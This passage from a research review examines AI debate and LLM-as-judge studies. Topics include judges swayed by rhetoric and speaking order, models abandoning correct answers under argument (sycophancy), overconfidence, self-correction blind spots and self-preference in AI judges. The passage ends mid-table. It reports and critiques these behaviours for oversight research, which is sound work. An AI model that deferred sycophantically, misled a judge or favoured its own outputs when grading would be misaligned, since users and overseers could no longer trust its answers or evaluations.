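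Some of the gain came from the quotations rather than the arguments. A GPT-4-Turbo judge did best when the debaters could submit only quotations, worse when it also read their arguments, and worst with arguments alone. The arguments seem to have given the debater on the wrong side more opportunity to mislead the judge.

Khan and colleagues list four biases in their model judges. The judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were weaker. They favoured answers in certain positions, and this bias was strongest in GPT-3.5-Turbo. They sometimes believed unverified quotations even though the prompt told them not to. They were also overconfident, while the human judges were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% sure of a verdict that it reversed when the two answers swapped places. Khan and colleagues capped the length of arguments and had the model judges read each debate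 in both orders, so these biases probably distort the main results less than they would without those precautions.

Debate helps less when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer directly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, points out that such debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

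Hiding the text from judges doesn't guarantee success either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. People picked the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did about as well as guessing. The questions were harder than those used by Khan and colleagues, who kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Liu and colleagues used the innocent suspect whom readers of each story were most inclined to blame.

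Liu and colleagues mainly tested whether rhetoric could move a verdict when the evidence stayed the same. They rewrote one debater's speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses in the judge: sticking with the first piece of information, overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon or preferring length. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. None of the four changes had a significant effect by itself. The longer speeches had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but they also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who found them more convincing wasn't necessarily biased.

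The 8.6-point effect comes from selected rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and moved none away from it. Ordinary debaters might have less effect, and debaters trained against human judges might have more.

Two of their other findings are weaker than they look. The gap between 63% and 41% suggests a strong preference for the first speaker, but part of it may come from some stories being harder than others. There were only four stories, and the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. People who correctly identified the altered side also chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%), perhaps because noticing the rhetoric protected them. But Liu and colleagues asked people to identify that side after the verdict, and someone who has just rejected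 a speaker may be more likely to call that speaker biased.

### What a fair judge does with a prior belief

A judge can weigh a debate fairly and still keep its first answer. Suppose it thinks answer A is 80% likely to be right, or odds of 4 to 1. It then hears an argument for B that is three times as likely to be available if B is right as if A is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds for A fall to 4 to 3, so A is now 57% likely to be right and the judge should still choose it.

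An unfair judge might give the same argument half its proper weight because it is biased against the conclusion. Evidence multiplies the odds, so at half weight the argument counts as a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of 3) instead of 3. The odds would fall to 4 to 1.7, leaving A at 70%. Both judges choose A, so the verdict doesn't show which one weighed the argument fairly.

One way to tell fair judges from those who keep to what they already believed is to give the same argument to judges who started on different sides and compare how far their log odds move. An argument that favours B by three to one moves a fair judge's log odds by log 3 towards B, wherever the judge started. Changes in percentage points can make one fair judge look more open-minded than another. After this argument, a fair judge who began 80% sure of A loses 23 points of confidence in A, while a fair judge who began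 80% sure of B gains only 12 points in B, though both gave the argument the same weight.

This method needs accurate confidence ratings, which overconfident model judges don't provide. A cruder test uses only the judge's answers. It measures whether the judge changes its answer more often when the opposing argument is right than when it is wrong, and whether the judge would have been more accurate if it had changed its answer more or less often.

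### COVID-19 claims

Data for this cruder test exist for people with strong opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Before and after a debate or a consultancy, participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and had relevant sources to cite.

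Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy left overall accuracy roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after), but it made mainstream judges less accurate (from 63.4% to 56.0%) and sceptics more accurate (from 59.3% to 64.3%). This is why Rahman and colleagues, who compare debate with consultancy, report a larger benefit from debate for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points).

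The consultancy sessions are the most useful for telling whether judges relied on prior knowledge or unfairly discounted the consultant's argument, because the consultant did not always agree with the judge and was not always right.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Sessions | Judge ended on the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Same | 90 | 81% |
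| Wrong | Opposite | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Opposite | 140 | 51% |

Judges ended on the consultant's answer in 86% of sessions where it matched their initial answer and in 60% where it didn't. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges would have been more accurate if they had resisted more. Opposing consultants were right only 37% of the time, so judges who ignored all of them would have scored 62.8% in those sessions. After listening, judges scored 58.7%. They did give way more often to consultants who were right, so the merits of the argument had some effect.

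When a consultant argued against their correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned it in about 61% of sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. Adding an opponent helped mainstream judges, who went from right to wrong in 23% of all their consultancies but only 9% of their debates.

Judges were less likely to correct a wrong answer after a debate if they had been confident in it. Those who had been unsure corrected 62% of their wrong answers, while those who had been very sure corrected 33%. The confident judges had some reason to trust themselves, since the reported rates imply that they were right about 70% of the time before the debate, compared with about 57% for the unsure judges. A fair judge who is right more often should need more persuading, but these data can't show whether the difference in correction rates was the right size.

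### Ten technologies

Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people have weaker opinions. They wrote 100 questions about ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. For one question, a debater argued that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and its opponent argued that the country had only paid for exploratory research. The second debater had to argue as though nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, so the first could easily reply by citing Concorde.

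The human part of the study collected 507 judgments in five experiments, and each participant judged only one session. Participants first said which of two general beliefs they held, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. Carro and colleagues used these answers to form two groups of roughly equal size, one with the correct belief and one with the incorrect belief. Participants then answered a specific question before and after the debate.

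Among the 92 people who answered the same question both times, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). It went from 61.7% to 70.2% in the group with the correct general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% in the other group, though neither change was significant by itself. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger increase than after debate.

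In another experiment, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a related one, to test whether the correction carried over. They scored 58.4%, almost the same as people who answered the debated question itself. Their score was not significantly better than chance, so it is only weak evidence that the debates changed people's wider beliefs.

In numbers of people, these percentages mean that 19 of the 54 who started out wrong switched to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who started out right switched to the wrong one. If the same 23 people had switched regardless of who was right, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right answer and 9 or 10 to the wrong one, so the debates did more than make people doubt their first answers.

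A false general belief also didn't seem to make people harder to correct. Debate corrected 13 of the 36 wrong answers in the group with the false belief and 6 of the 18 in the group with the true one, about a third in both cases. The first group gained more because it had more wrong answers to correct. These numbers are small, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable difference. In both groups, most people who began with a wrong answer kept it.

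### Why people and models are hard to compare

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but this change was not significant at the usual level (p = .068), and neither were the changes for the other three large models. These results may not justify the conclusion in the paper's title, that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models don't.

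But the people started with 41% of their answers correct, and the models with 85% or more. When a judge starts with few wrong answers, a debate can correct only those few but could change many right answers to wrong ones. The table gives the same results as shares of the answers that could have changed in each direction, calculated from the reported percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
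|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

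By this count, three of the five models did better than people, correcting a larger share of their wrong answers and giving up a smaller share of their right ones. Claude Sonnet 4 gave up right answers about as often as people did and corrected a smaller share of its wrong ones.

The effect of starting accuracy can be put in a formula. If a judge starts with accuracy a, corrects a share f of its wrong answers and loses a share s of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

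(1 − a)f − as.

With the human rates (f = 0.35, s = 0.11) and Claude Sonnet 4's starting accuracy, debate would lower accuracy by about 4 points. With Claude's rates and the human starting accuracy, it would raise accuracy by about 6. Whether the headline result is a gain or a loss therefore depends on each judge's starting accuracy. A judge with the human rates would gain from debate only if its starting accuracy were below about 77%.

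This calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same at a different starting point, which is doubtful. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong are probably hard or involve a strongly learned error, so correcting 43% of them may be more impressive than correcting 35% of the mistakes made by people who were mostly guessing. The model counts include each debate twice, once in each order, so 30 wrong answers may come from as few as 15 questions.

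Some of the answer key is also open to dispute. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from published sources, but no subject experts checked them. For example, a well-informed judge might reasonably object to the general statement, counted as true, that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs.

They suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why the models in Khan and colleagues' study, which knew nothing about the stories, gained so much. It also fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only when it is a better classifier than the judge.

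Small open models did much worse because, to a large extent, they chose whichever argument came first instead of weighing the arguments or keeping to their own view. Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first, and 27.3% when that argument came second. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap, with 83.3% when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant effect of order. In debates where the speakers take turns, the second speaker can have the advantage instead.

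### Judges told what to believe

Because the large models knew most of the answers, few of them started with a false belief that a debate could correct. Carro and colleagues therefore wrote a general belief, either true or false, into the judge's instructions. This helps because the same questions appear under both beliefs, so the judge no longer starts out wrong only on the hard ones.

Debate affected the models very differently when they had been instructed to hold a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% before the debate to 20.2% after it, and GPT-4o's rose from 17.7% to 26.8%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, which may be chance, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. GPT-5.2 corrected only 6 of its 165 wrong answers (4%), compared with 43% when it had no instructed belief, and it switched to wrong answers on 28 of the 33 questions it had initially answered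 correctly.

The judge appears to hear both sides and pick whatever supports its own, but it may simply have been following instructions, which would be less troubling. The judge was told to answer authentically from its assigned point of view, and to revise that view if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Because the debaters had to argue in line with the general beliefs, a transcript shows the judge which specific statement goes with its assigned belief. A model that was only playing its part would therefore play it more accurately after reading the debate. GPT-5.2's results with the true belief fit this explanation, since its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% and none of its right answers became wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that following instructions may account for part of their results.

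With a consultant, Claude Sonnet 4 moved the other way. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had the false one. It seems to have deferred somewhat to the only speaker it heard. An argument can therefore weaken a belief the judge was instructed to hold, but a second speaker who defends that belief appears to protect it, whether it is true or false.

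Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges personas based on their human participants' age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew about the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, and the participants themselves 70.1%. It isn't obvious why giving the model a participant's persona should make it more accurate than either. The personas also didn't make the model decide more like the people they represented. After debates, the model agreed with the participant on 66.1% of claims with a persona and 67.9% without one. Experiments with personas are therefore weak evidence of how people with those beliefs would judge.

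A cleaner experiment would give the judge a belief through evidence instead of instructions. Before the debate, each judge would read a genuine piece of evidence for one of the two answers, chosen at random, then give an answer and a confidence rating. Judges would face the same questions with the same knowledge, except for that piece of evidence, whose weight the researchers could measure separately. If judges then gave less weight to the argument that contradicted the evidence they had read, beyond what that evidence justified, that would be unfair discounting. The researchers would still have to show each debate in both orders, because otherwise they could mistake a preference for the first speaker for a preference for the judge's earlier belief.

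### Questions with no agreed answer

People tend to hold their strongest beliefs on political and moral questions, which often have no established correct answer. Carro and colleagues avoided such questions for this reason. An experiment can show that a debate changed a judge's mind about a tax or a border policy, but not whether the change was an improvement.

Researchers can test an AI judge for consistency by writing pairs of arguments that match in everything except the side they support, such as two speeches with equally strong evidence, one for raising a tax and one for cutting it. If the judge marks down an unsupported statistic in one speech, it should mark down an equally unsupported one in the other. But it is hard to make the pairs equal. If a judge prefers one side's speeches, it may be biased, or those speeches may be better. Asking another model to confirm that the pairs match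 doesn't solve this, because that model may be biased too. Human raters from both political camps would be a better check, since a pair that both camps rate as equal is unlikely to be badly mismatched.

If graders from several developers disagree about which speeches are fair, at least one of them is applying a different standard, but if they agree, they may still all lean the same way. A fair judge also doesn't have to split its verdicts equally between the two sides. Many political arguments rest on factual claims that are true or false, and a judge that treated all those arguments as equally sound would be ignoring the evidence.

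## Do models defend positions they have taken against opposing arguments?

A debater, critic or chatbot has already given an answer when an objection arrives, while a judge usually enters a debate without having given one. An objection can't correct a model that never concedes, but a model that always concedes will abandon right answers as readily as wrong ones.

A model can look defensive in three ways. It may keep an answer after reading good evidence against it, argue better for a side it agrees with, or leave an error in its own text that it would correct in someone else's. All three could come from not wanting to be wrong in a person, but the evidence for them in models comes from separate experiments, and they need not share a cause.

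A model is defensive if it gives an objection less weight because the answer being challenged is its own. As with judges, keeping an answer is not in itself unfair. To test for defensiveness, an experiment has to keep the answer and the objection the same and change only whose answer it is, and few experiments do this.

### Giving way to wrong arguments

Many models have the opposite fault and give up correct answers under very little pressure. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues (2024) in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change many of their answers. The question contains no argument, so a model that changes its answer is probably reacting to the hint that the user disagrees. Researchers call this deference sycophancy.

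Nikeghbal and colleagues tried to remove that hint and keep only the argument. They instructed a model to write one to ten sentences arguing for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the same model the question. If it answered correctly, they showed it the argument, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked again. In half of the tests, they also told the model that it had written this reasoning in an earlier session. The 2,052 questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 school, university and professional subjects. The table shows how often each model abandoned its correct answer.

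| Model | Anonymous argument | Model told that it wrote the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Even the lower rates can reduce a model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model starts with 90% of its answers right and someone always argues against whatever it says. If it abandoned right answers at GPT-5.1's rate of 23.4%, it would lose 21 percentage points of accuracy, and correcting every one of its mistakes would regain only 10. To avoid a net loss, it would have to abandon no more than 11% of its right answers, and all seven models abandoned more than that.

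Some of this yielding may be reasonable. Models gave up their answers least often in elementary mathematics (20.9%) and most often on moral disputes (80.8%), where a wrong answer is easier to defend and the answer key is easier to question. They also yielded more often when their first answer had contained more hedging, which would fit with their being less sure of it. But this can't explain why Llama-3.1-8B gave up nearly all of its answers. That model also refused to write 41.3% of the wrong arguments Nikeghbal and colleagues requested, so its reluctance to argue for false answers did not stop it from yielding to arguments for them.

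The study is a limited test of fair-mindedness. It challenged only correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the models that kept their answers would also have kept wrong ones. The prompt introduced the argument with "However" and then repeated the question, which could suggest that the first answer was wrong. Nikeghbal and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

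Lack of knowledge probably doesn't fully explain why models give in. Kim and Khashabi (2025), cited by Nikeghbal and colleagues, found that models often defer to a counterargument in conversation even when they can pick the right answer by comparing both sides together. A model might therefore judge a dispute reasonably well but do badly when it takes part in one.

How often another model's argument succeeded depended mostly on which model was challenged, which explained 76.7% of the variation. Which model wrote the argument explained 12.0%. The models that resisted best also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. For each question, Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the argument that had changed the most models' answers, and GPT-5.1 had written 24.4% of these. The selected arguments raised Qwen3.5-9B's rate of giving way from 45.8% to 69.4%. Some of that increase came from the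 selection itself, because the arguments were chosen for their effect on the same seven models.

Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the rate by 7.1 points on average. The answer it abandoned was also its own, so loyalty to its own words does not easily explain the increase. A model does have a sensible reason to be moved by the label, since having once reasoned its way to a different answer is evidence that its present answer is unreliable. That evidence was misleading here because the model had written the argument on instruction, which the prompt did not mention. Without the label, models showed no general preference for their own arguments, and arguments by other models were only 1.6 points less effective on average.

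### Evidence against the current answer

In other experiments, models seem too resistant to revising their conclusions. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested models on defeasible reasoning, in which later information can overturn a conclusion. If birds normally fly and Pip is a bird, it is reasonable to conclude that Pip flies, until we learn that Pip is a penguin. The experiments replaced familiar terms with invented words so that models couldn't answer from memory.

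Each conversation begins with some rules and a conclusion to assess, and then adds one fact at a time. After every fact the model says whether the conclusion holds, choosing from "yes", "no" and "unknown". A program works out the correct answer from the rules. Sadhu and colleagues looked at cases where the model's previous answer had been "yes" and defined

bias gap = accuracy on supporting facts − accuracy on undermining facts.

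On puzzles about default rules, GPT-5.1 answered about 97% of the questions correctly after supporting facts and 3.5% after undermining ones, a gap of 0.94. Across all the models and both types of puzzle, 17 of 19 gaps were statistically significant. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is nearly universal in these models.

The gap is real, but its name may be too strong. After a supporting fact, the correct answer is still "yes". A model that ignored the evidence and always repeated its last answer would therefore get every question with a supporting fact right and every question with an undermining fact wrong, giving a gap of 1. A model that tended to say "yes" would also show a gap. Sadhu and colleagues define no condition in which a model has said "no" and then receives evidence for "yes", which is needed to tell these explanations apart.

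Some of their other results don't easily fit with stubbornness. On the default-rule puzzles, GPT-5-mini answered only 20.3% of the questions correctly after undermining facts. But when the right answer changed during a stretch of conversation, it stuck to its initial answer only 2% of the time. It may have changed its answer too late, or changed it to "unknown" when the program required "no". Its bias gap was zero on puzzles about inheriting properties through a hierarchy of categories, where a general tendency to defend its answers should also have appeared.

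In the default-rule puzzles, Sadhu and colleagues also asked whether each new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the undermining facts as weakening, but it rarely gave the right answer about the conclusion itself. Under the benchmark's rules an exception defeats the conclusion, whereas someone can ordinarily agree that evidence weakens a claim and still think the claim is true. The correct labels therefore don't show that the model was defending a conclusion it had identified as defeated.

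The labels also depended on the order of the questions. When Gemma-4-31B labelled the fact before answering the question about the conclusion, it recognised 26.4% of the undermining facts, compared with 97.0% in the usual order. It is therefore doubtful that the model had a settled understanding of the evidence and then suppressed it.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before answering reduced its gap from 0.67 to 0.01, which suggests that the gap came from failing to work through the rules. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering but still had a gap of 0.67, so reasoning first does not close the gap for every model.

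A more direct test of defensiveness would put the same starting answer in the model's own turn in half the conversations and in another speaker's turn in the rest, then supply the same new facts in both. A defensive model would revise the answer less often when it appeared in the model's own turn.

### Confidence that rises under opposition

A model may also become more confident while an opponent is arguing against it. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, the debaters privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated ratings would average 50 however strong the arguments were.

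| Version (60 debates each) | After the opening speech | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| Two copies, told that each had a 50% chance | 50.0 | 57.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended up more than 75% sure of winning. The figure was 32.5% across all 240 debates, which also include a version where the debaters could see each other's ratings.

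The debates between copies of the same model are the most convincing evidence of overconfidence, because neither side had an advantage in skill. One side of a motion may be easier to defend, and a panel of AI judges ruled for the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. But this imbalance should have lowered one side's confidence as much as it raised the other's. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, rating their chance of winning at 65% on average, although their ratings varied much more than the models'.

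One explanation for the rise is the debate format. Each debater gave its rating after writing a new speech but before seeing its opponent's latest one, so the most recent material it had always favoured its own side. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the unseen speech, but these models apparently did not. Prasad and Nguyen found that asking the models to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise to about 3 points, from 67.0 to 70.1.

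Prasad and Nguyen call the increase anti-Bayesian, because opposing arguments ought to temper extreme confidence. They are right that both sides can't justifiably become more confident on average. But every version of the experiment had an opponent, so we can't tell whether opposition made the models more confident or whether writing three speeches for one side would have done so anyway. The ratings also measured confidence in winning rather than in being right, and a model can expect to win a debate for a position it rejects.

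### Arguing for what one believes

Debate experiments usually assign the sides, so a debater may have to argue against its own view. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined what difference this makes. It used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. These questions have no answer key, so the experiment measured persuasion, not accuracy.

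Carro and colleagues first recorded the prior beliefs of four models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Each model answered 300 questions five times, and its most frequent answer counted as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The models were very consistent on these, though a consistent answer is only a rough sign of belief.

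Before a debate, the experimenters gave a model a description of the judge, written to clash with the model's belief, and asked it to choose a side to defend. A model that put duty before retribution, for example, would face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The models often chose the side that would suit the judge over the one they believed in, but they rarely abandoned their beliefs when they had no description of the judge.

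Carro and colleagues call it sycophancy when a model picks the side the judge already favours, but the instructions told the models to convince the judge, so picking that side was good strategy. Either way, a model that drops its view before the debate begins is not defending that view against opposing arguments.

All four models had higher Elo ratings, a chess measure of playing strength based on wins and losses, when they defended their prior beliefs than when they argued against them. They had the same advantage in consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

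It may instead show that the debaters and the judge had similar views. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question in 84.5% of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. Most models would probably give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A debater who argued against taking the bribe would be defending its own belief and, very likely, the judge's.

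Another complication is that the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was instructed to be objective and did not play the character described to the debaters. A model arguing against its belief might have written its speech for a vindictive reader, and such a speech could easily fail to persuade Haiku.

Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question, without telling it which side matched that model's belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported, even though models won less often when they argued against their beliefs. Carro and colleagues suggest a parallel with human liars, who often tell more elaborate stories, but doubt how far it extends to AI systems.

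The judge's prior beliefs could explain both results. A model defending an unpopular answer has more to explain, so it may write a fuller argument and still lose because the judge rejects that answer. A study could test this by using only questions on which the two debaters disagree and running each debate before judges with opposite beliefs. If debaters still won more often when defending their own view, even before judges that rejected it, the judges' beliefs would be a less likely explanation for the advantage.

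The study also measured defensive style, counting an argument as defensive if it protected the speaker's position from criticism and as attacking if it challenged the opponent's case. GPT-5-chat judged which of two arguments was less attacking, and it chose the one against the debating model's belief 46.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Models therefore attacked slightly less when they argued for what they believed. The difference is statistically significant (p = .0027) but small, and it concerns the form of the speeches, not whether the models would change their minds.

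Speaking order had a clearer effect. Carro and colleagues ran sequential debates in both orders, and the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models. They describe this as a bias in the judge, but even a fair judge might find the second speaker more convincing, because that speaker has more information and the first can't answer its final speech. If one model always spoke second, researchers could easily mistake this advantage for stronger conviction or greater skill.

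### Errors in the model's own text

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) comes closest to changing only whether the position under test is the user's or the model's own. Tsui put the same error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message along with the question or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then replied to the message or continued from the error. Tsui used simple tasks, school maths problems with planted reasoning errors, and maths solutions containing errors made by other models.

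Let P(own) be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer after an error in its own turn, and P(user) the share when the error is in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − P(own) / P(user).

A blind spot of 0% means that a model corrects an error equally well whether or not it appears in the model's own turn, and 100% means that it never corrects an error in its own turn. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, so these models were only about a third as successful when the error appeared to be theirs. Missing knowledge can't explain the difference, because the models could correct such errors when they appeared elsewhere.

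When Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 86.8% of the errors in its own turn, up from 11.7% without the added word and about as many as with the mode on. One word is a weak argument, so it probably wouldn't persuade a model that was defending its answer. More probably, the model had treated its reply as finished, and "Wait" made it continue in a way that usually leads to a correction. However, every problem in the benchmark contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

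Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People who write example answers for models generally don't stop halfway to correct themselves. The typical example in five datasets of this kind contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", while the typical example in a dataset written by reasoning models contained 170. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On the school maths problems, the retrained model reached the right answer in 55.6% of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 36.3% when it was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot there was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%, compared with 97% before. Nearly all the training examples were about subjects other than maths, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting errors rather than new maths.

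Tsui also recorded the internal activations of two small models at the end of each error and calculated the average difference between the two conditions. Subtracting this difference while a model was processing an error in its own turn made it correct itself more often, while random changes of the same size mostly did not. The models therefore process an error differently depending on where in the conversation it appears. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in some other way.

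The model wrote none of the planted errors, so authorship may not explain this difference at all. The model also got a new turn to respond when the user stated a wrong answer, but had to contradict itself mid-reply when the error was in its own turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these factors and claims only an effect of conversational role.

The 64.5% figure is also a poor guide to how many of its real mistakes a model could fix. Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

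### Reviewing in a new session

If where an error appears in a conversation matters, reviewing the work in a new session might help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song planted five errors in each and had the same model review them under four conditions. Precision here is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors the reviewer found.

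| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The work and the original prompt | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

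The review in a new session was significantly better than a second review in the old one (p = .004), but not significantly better than a single review in the old one (p = .26). The latter comparison matters most to someone deciding whether to open a new session. Song had reported a significant advantage over a single review in the first version of the paper, but withdrew the claim after finding that one set of self-reviews could not be verified. Most of the error descriptions in that set appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have come unedited from the model. With that set included, the advantage would still have been significant (p = .043).

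The precision figures probably understate the reviewers' accuracy. Any reported problem that did not match a planted error counted as false, but work written by a model may contain real faults that nobody planted. Recall is not affected by this, and no condition found more than 28.3% of the planted errors. Even a reviewer that had never seen the original conversation, and so had no earlier decisions to defend, missed nearly three-quarters of them.

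The critic models in Elasky and colleagues' study also missed many errors in solutions by copies of themselves. Hiding who wrote a solution does not enable a model to recognise a mistake it would make again.

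## Do judges favour answers from their own model or its family?

An AI judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants, and family preference when it does the same for related models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that AI judges agreed well with people, but listed "self-enhancement" among the judges' biases. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could recognise their own text in tasks such as news summarisation, and that they preferred it.

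Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of test in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. A model comparing its own text with another model's may choose its own because that text really is better.

### Why a raw win rate misleads

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 questions, and X gives the better answer to 70 of them. Each model then judges all 100 pairs of answers and wrongly picks its own in five of them.

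| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| X's answers chosen | 75 | 65 |
| Y's answers chosen | 25 | 35 |

Judges X and Y are equally biased towards their own answers, although X prefers its own 75% of the time and Y only 35%. The bias shows up along each row, where the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. Each model's answers win 10 more questions when that model is the judge than when the other one is.

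Comparing only two judges can't show which one is biased. The gap would still be 10 if X were impartial and Y were twice as biased. Studies therefore compare each judge with several outside judges and use their average as a proxy for the right verdict, though that average may be wrong.

### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to four families of open models. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. One judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. The paper reports that no judge scored text it had written itself, so the design tests family preference rather than self-preference.

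An answer counts as a full win if the judge chooses it in both orders, and as half a win if the verdict flips when the answers change places. Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge family j gives to answers from family c. It breaks down into

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc,

where b_c is the general strength of family c's answers and γ_jc is the extra support they get from judge j in particular. The usual measure of bias takes a judge's support for its own family, f, and subtracts its average support for the other three. That comes to (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff), which includes the strength of the answers. Subtracting the support that the *other judges* give to family f leaves (4/3)γ_ff, and the strength drops out. (The factor of 4/3 arises because the γ terms sum to zero, so if one of the four is high, the other three must average a third as much below zero.)

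| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Usual measure (points) | Corrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
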